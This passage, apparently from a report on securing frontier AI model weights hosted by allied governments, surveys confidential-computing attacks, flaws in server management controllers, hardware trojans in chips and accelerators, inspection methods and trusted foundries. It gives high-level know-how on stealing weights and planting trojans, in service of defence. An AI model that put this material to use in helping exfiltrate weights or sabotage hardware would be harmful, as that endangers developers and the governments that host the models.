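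An integrity mode on Intel's fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors adds protection against attacks like Battering RAM. But Intel lists both product lines as affected by TEE.fail, so a developer can't solve the problem by insisting on newer Intel chips.

### When the host is a foreign state

A cloud company in Virginia has to stop a rogue technician from getting an hour with its servers. A foreign state that hosts the servers and wants the weights can dismiss the guards, remove a server and give its best engineers a month to work on it, after practising on identical machines. The developer would see a server go offline, which also happens when a memory module fails.

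Confidential computing still requires some trust in the host, although its appeal is that it seems to remove that need. Intel and AMD do not claim to protect against the attack that a host is best placed to carry out.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite RAND's condition that, for models that need security level 4 or 5, the protected area must resist physical attack. Intel and AMD say they don't promise this for their processors. A developer therefore can't claim to meet the condition by encrypting its weights and sending them to a ministry.

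Confidential computing is still useful among allies. Most allied governments have much to lose from stealing a model, including access to the next one. They are more likely to be careless than dishonest, and a Chinese or Russian hacker inside a Danish ministry's network usually can't fit a device to the motherboard. Hardware that hides the weights from the ministry's own administrators is worth having against that hacker, especially when the overhead is 3%.

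### New results in 2026

A software-only attack weakens even the protection against remote attackers, at least on older AMD chips. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) used it to extract the root secret behind attestation from EPYC Milan, AMD's first generation of processors with SEV-SNP. The attack requires full control of the server and its firmware, but confidential computing is supposed to protect data even from someone with that control. Shen and Qin loaded their firmware through the baseboard management controller, a small computer inside the server, so a flaw in that controller could give a remote intruder part of the control the attack requires.

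AMD designed its system to stay secure even if a key was stolen. Each firmware version gets its own signing key, which the chip derives by hashing a root secret a set number of times. Newer versions use fewer hashes, and nobody can practically reverse a hash, so an attacker who steals an old version's key can't work out a newer one. But an attacker who obtains the root secret can derive every version's key and make a compromised chip look fully updated.

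A firmware update can't restore trust in a chip after its root secret has leaked. AMD issued a security brief on the first part of the attack in May 2026. Shen and Qin demonstrated the attack only on Milan, so newer AMD processors may be safe from it, but a cautious developer would now refuse to release weights to any Milan server.

There is no general fix for the memory attacks either. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it can't change the memory encryption of existing processors through an update. In September 2026, Sakurai wrote that it is unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix. Much of the new work is instead about establishing which machine a developer is dealing with and who looks after it.

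### Approving individual machines

A developer can stop a thief with a second-hand server by releasing keys only to specific processors. Each chip has a unique identifier, which the maker's certificate ties to the chip's attestation key. A false report signed with another chip's key would carry the wrong identifier, so the key server would reject it.

Intel is turning this into a standard. In *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)*, Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney (2026) propose a signed statement that a particular machine belongs to a named owner. Sakurai's TEE Anchor does something similar for Intel, AMD and Arm chips. The organisation that runs a machine signs the machine's identifier, and the key server checks that signature as well as the chip maker's. In Sakurai's tests on Intel machines, the extra check took about 5 milliseconds.

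Flashbots' *Mind The Gap* describes another method that adds proof from a separate security chip in the data centre. Sakurai objects that this takes 300 to 550 milliseconds and adds another component that could be attacked. The delay matters less than the extra component, since a server needs the check only when it starts.

AMD also lets cloud companies sign reports with a key of their own, but it doesn't appear to offer this to other organisations. Shen and Qin note that the chip's ordinary key protects the cloud company's key during delivery, so on Milan the cloud company's key probably has the same weakness.

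All these methods help a developer tell a server in a ministry's basement from one in a thief's workshop, but none of them helps if the ministry itself tries to steal the model. Sakurai states that his design assumes attackers can't physically reach the organisation's machines.

### Seals and guards

An approved machine therefore also needs physical protection. A tamper-evident enclosure shows whether someone has opened it, perhaps through a broken seal or a sensor. The Proof of Cloud Alliance, which keeps a shared register of machines in known locations, uses tamper-evident radio tags, according to Sakurai. It also requires members to witness a machine's location in person and to approve new entries by majority vote.

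I know of no published test on AI servers that settles how well such enclosures resist a state. Even a perfect seal reveals tampering only after the weights may have been stolen. An enclosure that cuts the power and erases the keys when it detects tampering would be better. False alarms would be easy to recover from, since the developer could inspect the server and release the keys again. A state with enough time might still use a spare unit to learn how to defeat the sensors.

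Guards can prevent an attack if they answer to the developer or its government. They would have to watch repairs especially closely, because technicians routinely replace faulty memory modules and the attacks of 2025 used the same slots. The developer could send its own technicians and keep its key server switched off until they had inspected the machine. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key server offline by default for particularly risky models, though their concern was unexpected decryption attempts, not inspections.

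Guards and a list of approved processors are both necessary. A thief can attack a processor on the list if it is unguarded, or ignore the guarded building and use a key from another processor if there is no list.

### Keys held by several parties

Some of the remaining risk comes from the people who control the key. Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* recommends that no single person have lasting access to critical systems, and that engineers ask a colleague for time-limited access each time they need it and give a reason. Among allies, the developer, the host government and a third country could each hold part of a key, so that at least two of them would have to agree before the model starts.

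Cryptographers can use a straight line to split a key among three holders so that any two can recover it. Suppose the key is 7. The developer chooses a slope at random, say 3, so that the line has height 7 at position 0, 10 at position 1, 13 at position 2 and 16 at position 3. Each holder gets one of the last three points. Any two points determine the line and therefore the key, which is its height at 0, while one point alone leaves every key possible. Real systems apply the same principle with enormous numbers and arithmetic that wraps around.

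Sharing a key among three holders can improve both secrecy and reliability. To use invented numbers, if each holder had an independent 2% chance a year of having its part stolen, the chance that a thief got at least two parts would be about 0.12%. If each holder were reachable 99% of the time, at least two would be reachable 99.97% of the time. The effect on speed should be negligible, because the holders act only when a server starts.

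Shared control doesn't protect against forged attestation if all three holders accept the same Intel signature as proof, because one forgery would deceive them all. Anthropic has said it is exploring key servers run by other parties that would validate the code independently. These would help more if each also checked something different. For example, the developer could check the processor's identifier, and the third country's inspectors could confirm that the enclosure was intact.

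The choice of holders also determines who can cut off the model. If any two of the three parts are enough to run it, the developer could not stop the host as long as the third country sided with the host. That would have reassured allies in June 2026, when Anthropic had to switch off Fable and Mythos. But the host and the third country could also start the model against the developer's wishes, and an American developer or the US government may refuse such an arrangement.

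## Weaknesses in server management controllers: the AMI MegaRAC case

Guards, approved chips and divided keys protect the processor and accelerators that run a model. The same server board usually also carries a much smaller computer called the baseboard management controller, which can restart the server and replace its software. In June 2025 the US government found that attackers were exploiting a flaw that let them take over such controllers without a password. The faulty code came from one American company, AMI, but at least eight brands had sold products containing it.

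### A second computer inside the server

A large data centre may have tens of thousands of servers and only a few technicians on site. When a server crashes, an administrator in another city can log in to its controller instead of sending someone to the rack. Through the controller, the administrator can switch the power off and on, see the screen, type commands and boot the server from a disk image sent over the network. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* adds that administrators use controllers to monitor hardware and install firmware, even on machines that are switched off.

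The controller can do this because it doesn't depend on the computer it manages. *Lights Out* (Moore, 2026), a talk at the Black Hat security conference, describes the controller as a machine with its own processor, memory, storage, operating system and user accounts. It starts as soon as the server has mains power, before the main system starts, and keeps running after the main system shuts down.

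This independence also makes an intruder hard to remove. The controller's firmware is on a separate flash chip, so reinstalling the main system or replacing the server's disk doesn't affect it. Updating the controller's firmware may not remove the intruder either, because the old firmware may take part in the update and report the result. iLOBleed, a malicious program that researchers found in HPE controllers in 2021, faked the firmware upgrade and stayed in place. According to *A Historic First*, by the firmware security company Eclypsium, the company showed in 2019 that malicious controller firmware could survive when a cloud company passed a rented server from one customer to the next.

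An intruder who takes over a controller doesn't automatically get the model's weights. If the disks are unencrypted, he can start the server from his own disk image and copy the file. If the server uses confidential computing, the key server should unlock the weights only for software it recognises. That protection has gaps, since Shen and Qin loaded the firmware for their attack on AMD's Milan processors through the controller. Even without the weights, an intruder can switch the server off, which could be nearly as bad for a ministry in a crisis.

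### The MegaRAC flaw and its fix

MegaRAC is the controller firmware that AMI sells to server makers. The flaw, CVE-2024-54085, is an authentication bypass by spoofing. The controller accepted some requests without a password if they seemed to come from its own server, and an attacker could fake that origin. According to The Stack, the attacker could then create a new administrator account.

*CVE-2024-54085* (2025), a record kept by Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, gives the flaw a score of 10.0, the maximum, on version 4 of the standard severity scale and 9.8 on version 3. Eclypsium's *Remotely Exploitable AMI Vulnerabilities Introduce Risk In Cloud Infrastructure Supply Chain* still gives a version 4 score of 9.4 for a controller that attackers can't reach from the internet. Eclypsium found roughly 1,000 potentially vulnerable controllers exposed to the internet.

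The Stack lists Asus, ASRock, Blackcore, HPE, Gigabyte, NetApp, Lenovo and Siemens among the affected brands. Eclypsium confirmed the flaw on an Asus server and on HPE's Cray XD670. The XD670 holds eight Nvidia accelerators, and an ally might buy one to host a large model.

Eclypsium discovered the flaw while examining AMI's fix for a similar one from 2023. AMI released a new fix on 11 March 2025. Because AMI supplies code to server makers, each maker had to build the fix into its own firmware, publish an update and notify its customers before operators could install it. Operators then had to take their servers out of service for the installation. HPE and Lenovo released updates early. Some businesses were still waiting for complete patches in late June, according to GIXtools' *AMI MegaRAC authentication bypass flaw is being exploitated, CISA warns*.

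CISA (2025), the US cybersecurity agency, added the flaw to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit on 25 June, 106 days after AMI's fix. Eclypsium says it was the first controller flaw in the catalogue. NIST's *CVE-2024-54085*, the flaw's entry in the US government's vulnerability database, lists a deadline of 16 July for federal civilian agencies to apply the fix or other protections, or else stop using the product.

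CISA adds a flaw to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities only when it has evidence of active exploitation, so the attacks were probably real. But its notice does not name an attacker or victim, describe the attacks, or show whether they affected an AI data centre. Eclypsium's argument that such sites will attract state hackers is plausible, though the company sells protection against this kind of attack.

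### One supplier behind many brands

A buyer can't tell from a server's brand who wrote its controller firmware. After an earlier set of flaws, iTnews' *Vulnerabilities in "lights out" server management firmware* listed 15 companies that used AMI's controllers, including Dell, HPE, Huawei, Lenovo and Nvidia. HPE makes its own controller, iLO, for many of its servers but used AMI's firmware in the XD670.

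Suppose a ministry buys its servers from three makers so that one flaw can't shut down all of them, and each firmware has a 10% chance of a serious flaw in a given year (an invented figure). If the three makers use unrelated firmware, the chance that all three have a serious flaw in the same year is 0.1% (0.1³). If all three use the same firmware, the chance is 10%, the same as if the ministry had bought from one maker.

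Using different firmware across servers increases the risk of theft, because if every server holds a copy of the weights, a thief needs only one vulnerable brand. If a single firmware has a 10% chance of a serious flaw, the chance that at least one of three unrelated firmwares has one is 27% (1 − 0.9³). A developer worried about its weights should therefore prefer to keep them on one well-examined type of server, even though a ministry worried about outages should want different firmware.

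Firmware that server makers write themselves can also have serious flaws. Network World (2026) reported that in April 2026 Cisco had to patch a critical flaw in its own management controller. Moore, who founded the network-scanning company runZero, used AI models to examine firmware from 40 suppliers and reported 123 confirmed flaws, nine of them critical, in products from 31 of the suppliers.

Many makers are moving to OpenBMC, free controller firmware that anyone can inspect. Moore expects it to become the norm and lists Supermicro, Dell and Nvidia among its users. An allied government could examine the code, which it usually can't do with a supplier's private firmware. But a mistake in OpenBMC would spread at least as widely as one in MegaRAC, and runZero disclosed critical flaws in OpenBMC in September 2026, according to *Lights Out* (todb, 2026).

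The firmware that starts a server's main system has the same problem. Slashdot's *Code-Execution Flaw In UEFI Firmware Threatens Most Servers On Planet Earth* (2026) reports that in October 2026 researchers disclosed a flaw, rated 9.5 out of 10 for severity, in EDK II, open-source code that most server makers build on. The firmware suppliers AMI, Insyde and Phoenix all use this code, according to ServerNews' *В UEFI найдена критическая уязвимость* (2026). A buyer who switched from AMI to a competitor to spread the risk could still have received servers with the same flaw.

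### Supermicro's firmware checks

Unlike the MegaRAC flaw, which let an intruder in, the flaws in Supermicro's firmware could let an intruder stay. Before a controller installs new firmware, it should check a digital signature, which shows that the maker approved the file and that nobody has altered it since. In January 2025 Supermicro patched an error in this check. *Broken Trust* (Ivanov, 2025) explains that the security company Binarly then found a way round the patch and a similar error in other Supermicro products. In both cases, a specially prepared file could pass the check even though Supermicro had never signed its contents.

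Supermicro's next fix was also incomplete. Binarly's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass* describes another flaw that remained after it. Ivanov (2026) hopes that *Have you patched?*, the third article in his series, will be the last.

The Hacker News (2025) reports medium severity scores of 6.6 and 6.4 for the two flaws of September 2025, partly because an attacker needs administrator rights on the controller. The scores understate the danger to an ally that buys used servers or rents them, since a previous user may have had those rights. US officials knew of no exploitation of one of the flaws when they assessed it that month, according to GCVE's *CVE-2025-7937* (2025).

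### Bloomberg's report of spy chips

Supermicro had already faced a much more dramatic allegation in October 2018, when Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese spies had put tiny chips on its server boards to create a hidden way in. The article said that the operation had reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon, and that people inside Apple had found such chips in 2015.

All three companies denied it in detail. Amazon said it had never found modified hardware or malicious chips on Supermicro boards in any of its systems, according to CyberScoop's *DHS, Apple push back on Bloomberg supply chain story*. Apple said it had never found malicious chips in any server.

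Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said it had "no reason to doubt the detailed assessments made by AWS and Apple". The US Department of Homeland Security made a similar statement the next day. These statements support the companies, but neither agency said it had examined the servers, and both limited their remarks to what they knew at the time. HSToday noted that the FBI and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence declined to comment and that Bloomberg stood by its reporting.

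The main problem with Bloomberg's story is that, eight years later, independent researchers still have not publicly examined one of the alleged chips. Cluley, in *Department of Homeland Security and GCHQ back Apple and Amazon’s denials*, pointed out that nobody seemed to have physical access to an allegedly compromised server. Schneier (2018), in *That Bloomberg Supply-Chain-Hack Story*, thought the attack plausible but the story false, because a photograph would have appeared by then if someone had planted chips on a large scale. His argument would be weak if Bloomberg had described only three or four compromised boards, but it described a large operation.

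Schneier also noted that spies have easier and less obvious ways to plant a backdoor. The controller flaws support his point, since an intruder can use them to take over a server through its firmware without touching the board.

| | MegaRAC flaw | Supermicro firmware checks | Alleged spy chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| What outsiders can examine | The firmware and AMI's fix | The firmware and several fixes | No chip or board |
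| Use by attackers | CISA found active exploitation in June 2025 | None known to US officials in September 2025 | Bloomberg's sources alleged it; the companies denied it |
| Apparent cause | Programming error | Design errors and incomplete fixes | Sabotage, if true |
| Remedy | Install the server maker's update | Install the latest update | Replace the board |

None of this rules out hardware sabotage, and changes inside a chip would be harder to find than an extra chip on a board. But a government with a limited budget should deal with the documented flaws first.

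### Separate networks and signed firmware

In May 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published SP 800-234, a security guide for high-performance computing systems, the kind used to train large AI models. NIST adapted 60 measures from its general catalogue, SP 800-53, to these systems, trying not to slow them down too much (NIST, 2026). The guide starts from the catalogue's moderate level, so it is less strict than FedRAMP High, the standard in the 2025 weights rule. Operators may add measures, and anyone holding frontier weights should add explicit rules for management controllers.

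The usual first defence is to put controllers on a separate network, away from ordinary users and the internet. CISA (2023) and the National Security Agency jointly recommended this, and warned that operators often overlook network separation, strong passwords and firmware updates. In July 2026 researchers still found 36,872 controller interfaces on the public internet, according to The Hacker News' *24,650 Internet-Exposed BMCs Disclose IPMI Password Hashes Before Login* (2026).

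Putting management controllers on a separate network may not fully isolate them. On many boards the controller can share the server's ordinary network port, and an intruder who controls the main system can often reach the controller from inside the machine. The intruder can also use one hijacked controller to attack others on the same management network. Eclypsium warns that an intruder could force them all to restart endlessly. Moore recommends a dedicated port and, where possible, a separate network segment for each controller.

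Operators may also neglect controllers that they think are safely hidden. In Moore's scans, an attacker without a password could easily have exploited 23% of the management devices on the public internet and 29% of those in a sample of internal networks. Excluding the thousands of decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers raises the internet figure to about 29% as well, so the hidden devices were in no better condition than the exposed ones.

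Signature checks should stop an intruder from installing his own firmware if they work, but Supermicro's did not. Even a perfect check only verifies where the firmware came from. It would not have made the vulnerable versions of MegaRAC safer, because AMI produced them itself.

Measured start-up, on which attestation relies, adds signed hashes of the firmware that ran. To be useful here, the measurements must include the controller's firmware and come from a separate security chip, because iLOBleed showed that a compromised controller can report a false firmware version. The measurements are also taken only at start-up, and a controller may run for months between starts. If an intruder creates an administrator account during that time, the firmware's hash does not change.

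### Component lists and inspection

When AMI announced its fix, each operator had to find out which of its servers ran MegaRAC. A software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the components in a product, makes this a quick search. The flaw affected 12.x versions before 12.7 and 13.x versions before 13.5, so a list that includes version numbers would also show which servers needed the fix.

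In May 2026 the G7 (2026) published its first guidance on software bills of materials (SBOMs) for AI systems. The guidance supplements general SBOMs, because AI systems are also software. It groups its information under seven headings, including infrastructure, according to OffSeq's *G7 Countries Release AI SBOM Guidance*. In July, security agencies from more than a dozen countries updated the minimum contents of general SBOMs in CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026).

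The G7 guidance is voluntary, so an ally that wants a component list has to require one in the purchase contract. The contract should ask explicitly for the controller firmware's supplier and version, since a supplier could otherwise fill in "infrastructure" with little more than the type of accelerator. The list can't show flaws that nobody has found, and a saboteur is unlikely to include a chip they planted.

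The buyer can inspect the machine on arrival to check whether it matches the list. Eclypsium says new equipment almost always arrives with old firmware, so the buyer should update every server before loading a model. Reading the controller's flash chip with outside equipment is more reliable than relying on the version the controller reports, but it takes much longer.

Checking only a sample works badly against targeted tampering. If someone has altered five servers in a delivery of 1,000 and the buyer thoroughly inspects 50 at random, the chance of finding at least one altered server is about 23%. If only one server is altered, the chance falls to 5%. A buyer can feasibly inspect all of the few servers that will hold a frontier model's weights.

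## Hidden changes to chips during manufacture

A hardware trojan is a hidden malicious change to a chip's circuits. Inspecting a server on delivery may reveal an extra chip on the board, but it will not reveal an extra circuit inside a chip. Nobody has publicly confirmed a hardware trojan in a commercial AI accelerator, but this is only mildly reassuring because very few people have the equipment, design files and time to look for one. In 2023, a team led from Bochum, Germany, tested how well such a search works on chips far smaller than an accelerator.

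### Where a trojan could enter

Chip designers usually buy some finished circuit blocks from other companies and use design software to build the rest from a library of standard cells, tiny ready-made circuits that each do one logical operation. They send the finished layout as a file to the foundry, which turns it into masks, the stencils for printing circuits on silicon. A trojan could come from the seller of a block, the design software, a foundry employee or an intruder who alters the file on its way to the foundry.

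In the NIST paper *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain*, Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues (2025) consider a malicious designer more dangerous than a malicious manufacturer, because the designer knows the circuit well enough to choose a trigger that tests will almost never hit. On their scale, which only ranks the threats, a conspiracy of everyone in the chain scores 10, compared with 8 without the manufacturer and 6 without the designer.

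Rekhi and colleagues also say that nobody can insert a trojan once packaging has begun, but this is true only of the circuits inside one chip. A dishonest employee at the packaging plant could still substitute an altered memory chip, and a corrupt test house could pass chips it knows to be bad.

Researchers have recently used design tools to insert trojans. *FINN-Tro* (2026) attacks FINN, a program that converts a neural network into a circuit. The trojan enters while FINN is generating the circuit's code and leaves the original model and its weights untouched, so a checksum of the weights would not reveal it. After a counter reaches a set value, the circuit distorts the model's scores, which makes its answers worse. The trojan passed every check in the design process and worked at almost normal speed on a physical PYNQ-Z1, a small reprogrammable board popular in teaching. The experiment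 is therefore stronger evidence about the design software than about Nvidia's chips.

A designer can also buy a cell library that already contains a trojan. In *An Automated Framework for Generating Stealthy Cell-Embedded Hardware Trojans*, Saravanan, Paria and colleagues (2026) hid malicious behaviour inside the standard cells. Researchers usually test their detection methods on changes to the wiring between cells and assume the cells themselves are safe.

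### What a trojan could do in an accelerator

The simplest trojan makes the chip fail at a chosen moment. A particular input or a count of clock ticks could trigger it, and a counter works just as well on an air-gapped network. A ministry that hosts its own model so that no foreign party can shut it off might still be running it on chips that contain such a trojan.

*Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) adds that trojans in accelerators could extract information, corrupt a model or give it a backdoor. Confidential computing would not prevent this, because a trojan inside the accelerator could read data after it is decrypted. To steal the weights, though, the trojan would still have to get a terabyte of data out of the building despite any cap on outgoing data.

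Weakening the encryption takes much less traffic. Suppose an accelerator is meant to choose a 256-bit key at random, but a trojan fixes all but 40 of the bits. The key would look normal, but an attacker who knew the pattern would need at most 2⁴⁰ guesses, or about 1.1 trillion. At a billion guesses a second, he would find the key within about 18 minutes. He could then decrypt any weights he had recorded on their way from the processor to the accelerator.

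### The A2 experiment

Yang, Hicks and colleagues (2016) showed in *A2* that a foundry could compromise a processor by adding a single gate (a minimal logic circuit). They placed the gate in an empty spot in the finished layout of a simple open-source processor and had the chip made. The gate stayed dormant while the chip ran a range of ordinary test programs. When the team ran a program written to activate the gate, that program gained full control of the processor.

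The team had the advantage of a small processor with a public design. A foundry employee who wanted to do the same to an accelerator would first have to work out which wire mattered among tens of billions of transistors. That would take great skill, although a foundry that makes several generations of a company's chips would have years to study them.

Ordinary testing is unlikely to catch such a change. If a trojan activates only on one particular 64-bit number, a tester who tries a billion numbers a second needs up to 585 years to find it. Testers can also look for oddities in a chip's power use or timing. According to *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015), this typically works only if the trojan is at least a 1,000th to a 10,000th of the chip's size. In a chip with a billion cells, a trojan of fewer than 100,000 cells could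 therefore go unnoticed. The estimate is old, but a single gate is far below that size.

Designers can build sensors into the chip to detect changes, but the foundry makes the sensors too and could alter them.

### Comparing real chips with their designs

The remaining option is to inspect the circuits. In *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), Puschner, Moos and colleagues compared microscope images of four real chips with their design files. Each chip came from a different manufacturing generation. The industry names these generations in nanometres (nm), with smaller numbers for newer, denser processes. One team member played the attacker, and the others searched without knowing what he had changed or where.

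Nobody could add a trojan to a finished chip, so Thorben Moos, acting as the attacker, altered the design files instead. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* explains that he had both the chips and the files because he had designed the chips for his doctorate. He made ten changes to the design files for each chip. In four places, the altered file showed only filler where the chip had a logic cell. In the other six, the file showed a different logic cell from the one in the chip.

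The searchers milled and etched away the silicon from the back of each chip to expose the lowest layer, where the cells are. They took several thousand images with an electron microscope. Software then cropped each cell from the images and compared it with others of the same type.

| Generation | Cells | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | False alarms | Imaging time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
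| 90 nm | 453,850 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 | 36 hours |

The researchers found 37 of the 40 changes and raised 517 false alarms among 3.4 million cells. Puschner expressed "cautious optimism". All three changes they missed were replaced cells on the 28 nm chip, where a speck of dust can hide a whole row of cells. They thought a clean room, a better microscope and better software would help.

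### Cells that look the same

Better images would help less than the team hoped. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed the same images with a new method. They reduced each cell to the positions of its vias, small vertical contacts that appear as bright dots, and averaged 50 examples of each cell type to remove dust and noise.

Their method found all 24 replaced cells, including the three that the first team had missed. At 28 nm it also cut the false alarms for replaced cells from 343 to 91. But at 65 nm it produced more than 5,000 false alarms because it mistook bright flaws in the images for vias.

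But Moos chose his changes at random, whereas a real attacker would choose carefully. In every generation, Dorschel and colleagues found pairs of cells that look identical or nearly identical but do different things. Most are opposites, such as a buffer, which passes a signal on, and an inverter, which reverses it. In the 28 nm library, five such pairs had exactly the same pattern of vias, so even a perfectly clean, sharp image of this kind would not distinguish them.

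To show that this matters, the team designed a trojan for Ibex, another small open-source processor. Swapping two cells in the 28 nm version caused the processor to treat every program as fully privileged. The team did not have the chip made. The trojan is always on, so simple tests of the privilege system would expose it. Hiding it behind a trigger would take more cells.

Designers can defend against such swaps by telling their software not to use cells that have a lookalike. An attacker could still swap in one of the excluded cells, but it would no longer resemble the cell it replaced. At 28 nm, this meant excluding nine types of cell, which made the test design 0.013% larger and its timing about 0.05% worse. With penalties this small, accelerator designers seem to have little reason not to do the same.

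### From a test chip to an accelerator

The 28 nm test area measured 0.962 mm². The largest chips are close to the limit of what a chipmaking machine can print in one exposure, which the National Academies' *Strategies to Enable Assured Access to Semiconductors for the Department of Defense* (2024) puts at under 900 mm². As an illustration, suppose a chip of 800 mm² had the same density of cells, rate of false alarms and imaging speed as the test chip:

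- cells: 1,467,851 ÷ 0.962 × 800 ≈ 1.2 billion;
- false alarms: 360 ÷ 0.962 × 800 ≈ 300,000;
- imaging time: 36 hours ÷ 0.962 × 800 ≈ 30,000 hours, or 3.4 years on one microscope.

At one minute per alarm, an analyst would need 5,000 hours, or nearly three working years, to find perhaps two altered cells. Dorschel's method would reduce the alarms to about 90,000, and using ten microscopes would cut the imaging to four months. A government could afford to check one chip this way.

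A real accelerator would differ from this example. Much of its area is memory, which doesn't consist of standard cells, but accelerators also use processes several generations newer than 28 nm, with more cells in the same area and finer details to photograph. Cells also seem to look more alike as they shrink. On the Dorschel team's scale, where 1 means identical, the average similarity between different cells was 0.35 to 0.37 in the three older generations and 0.5 at 28 nm. The team expects the trend to continue, though it had data from only one 28 nm library.

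Packaging adds to the work, because a full inspection of an accelerator would include its stacked memory and so cover dozens of chips. The inspector would have to separate each stack without ruining the layers inside. The memory makers own their chip designs and would probably be reluctant to share the files. Some new processes also obstruct the view. Intel's 18A, for example, runs power lines across the back of the chip, the side that Puschner's team photographed, so an inspector would have to remove that wiring first.

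### What a destroyed chip shows about the others

Grinding a chip down to inspect it destroys it, so the chips in a data centre have never been inspected this way.

If an intruder altered the design file before the foundry made the masks, every chip printed from those masks has the trojan, so destructively inspecting one chip could reveal it. Altering the file is probably the easiest attack, since one person with access to it can do it alone. Inspecting even one or two chips is therefore worthwhile.

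Sampling is much less useful against a foundry that keeps a second set of masks for one customer's order. Suppose 100 accelerators in a delivery of 10,000 have a trojan. Destroying five at random to inspect them gives about a 5% chance of finding a trojan. For a 95% chance, the buyer would have to destroy about 300, which is infeasible at 3.4 years of microscope time each.

Some methods can inspect a chip without destroying it, but Dorschel and colleagues note that X-ray imaging at the necessary resolution has so far required a particle accelerator, and that infrared imaging is not sharp enough. Some trojans don't change the shape of the circuit. For example, a foundry can alter the chemical treatment of a few transistors so that a signal is always on or always off. Special electron microscopy can show this change, but it costs too much to be practical for a whole chip.

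### Trusted factories

The Pentagon's older approach was to control the factory. Its Trusted Foundry programme accredits plants that make chips for weapons and other sensitive systems. IBM ran the main one until GlobalFoundries bought its factories in 2015. In 2023 GlobalFoundries won a third ten-year contract, worth $3.1 billion, according to I-Connect007's *U.S. Government Awards GlobalFoundries New $3.1 Billion, 10-Year Contract*. That sum covers chips as well as security, so it doesn't show what the security alone costs.

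The larger drawback has been outdated technology. Merritt (2017), in *U.S. Paves Roads to Trusted Fabs*, reported that the Pentagon's one trusted source could make nothing finer than 32 nm, when phones already contained 10 nm chips. Officials hoped that new techniques would let them trust any foundry by 2019. In 2024, the National Academies still told the Pentagon that it could have a trusted chip or a most advanced one, but "cannot have both in the same chip" as long as foreign companies led.

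A leading chip factory remains state of the art for three to five years and has to sell enormous numbers of chips in that time to pay for itself. The Pentagon buys few chips, so a factory that mainly serves it falls behind. The National Academies concluded that the military would have to share commercial factories and give up some of its usual security controls. They also estimated that making chips in the United States costs 20% to 30% more, largely because other countries subsidise their factories.

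Secure Enclave aims to make advanced chips for the US government under trusted conditions. In September 2024, Intel announced an award of up to $3 billion for the work (Intel, 2024). Intel would use 18A, its newest process in production, so the technology lag is far smaller than at GlobalFoundries. In July 2026, Intel said it had finished RAMP-C, a preparatory programme in which defence and commercial companies tried out the process, and suggested that allied governments could copy the approach (Intel, 2026).

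This work has not yet produced an accelerator that an ally could use for a frontier model. Nvidia ran test chips under RAMP-C but has not committed to manufacturing at Intel, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel closes out RAMP-C production pilot*. Intel has named no customers for Secure Enclave, perhaps only because the work is secret. Its foundry business had an operating loss of $2.1 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and earned only $293 million from outside customers.

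The US government has also given up some control over Intel's timetable. According to GAO's *Semiconductors* (2026), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, the Commerce Department removed the unmet milestones from Intel's separate $7.865 billion commercial award in August 2025, in exchange for shares in the company. Intel's commercial projects now count as complete once the company has spent that sum on eligible costs. Secure Enclave has its own funding, but it also depends on Intel staying at the leading edge of chipmaking.

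Using a trusted factory blocks only one route for inserting a trojan. The factory would still manufacture a trojan hidden in a purchased design block, and it would not secure memory chips made elsewhere. An ally would also have to accept the US government's judgement of who is trustworthy. Most NATO members would find that easier than depending on factories in Taiwan, but after June 2026 some would want to see the plant for themselves.

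### Checking chips from any factory

Verification would let allies keep buying the best accelerators from the factories that already make them, but its technical limits are severe, especially for buyers. *COVERT* (2026) points out that existing detection methods need a known clean design for comparison, access to the inside of the design, or design changes that make checking easier. Someone who buys a finished processor has none of these. For example, even if a Danish ministry could image an Nvidia chip perfectly, it would not have Nvidia's layout file to compare the image with.

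Automatic detection of trojans in a chip's design is not ready to replace inspection under a microscope. *Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs* (Popryho, Pal and Partin-Vaisband, 2025) reports that leading machine-learning detectors failed to find trojan-like patterns planted in designs of realistic size. The same team built both the patterns and the test, so other researchers should repeat it. Still, earlier public test designs were much smaller, and good results on those are probably weak evidence that a detector would work on an AI accelerator.

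Dorschel and colleagues suggest taking the cheap steps first. The designer should restrict who can open its files, log every change, and sign the files so that the foundry can detect alterations. It should also exclude lookalike cells and run electrical tests on every chip. Paying for microscopes makes sense only after these steps, with the chemical-sensitive kind reserved for the most critical designs.

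Nvidia and its competitors would have to do most of this work, and a single small ally has little power to demand it. Several allies buying together could make it a condition of purchase, and could pay for one laboratory to inspect a few chips from each new design, destroying them in the process. Nvidia would have to show that laboratory its layouts, which are among its most valuable secrets. The inspectors would need vetting and a separate, guarded building, because a thief who copied the layouts would learn where to put a trojan.

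## Location checks and alleged backdoors in Nvidia chips

In July 2025 China's internet regulator accused Nvidia of selling chips that someone could track and switch off remotely. Nvidia denied it. A buyer can hardly check, because searching a modern accelerator for hidden circuits would take years of microscope time and Nvidia's own layout files. The US Congress has been working on a law to make exported AI chips traceable, so that smugglers can't move them to China undetected. US allies buy the same chips, so the checks would apply to them too.

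### The H20 allegation

The H20 is a slower accelerator that Nvidia designed for China to stay within American export limits. Fortune (2025) reported that on 31 July 2025, about two weeks after Nvidia said the US government would let sales resume, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company to explain "backdoor safety risks" in the chip. A backdoor is a hidden way into a system that bypasses its normal protection.

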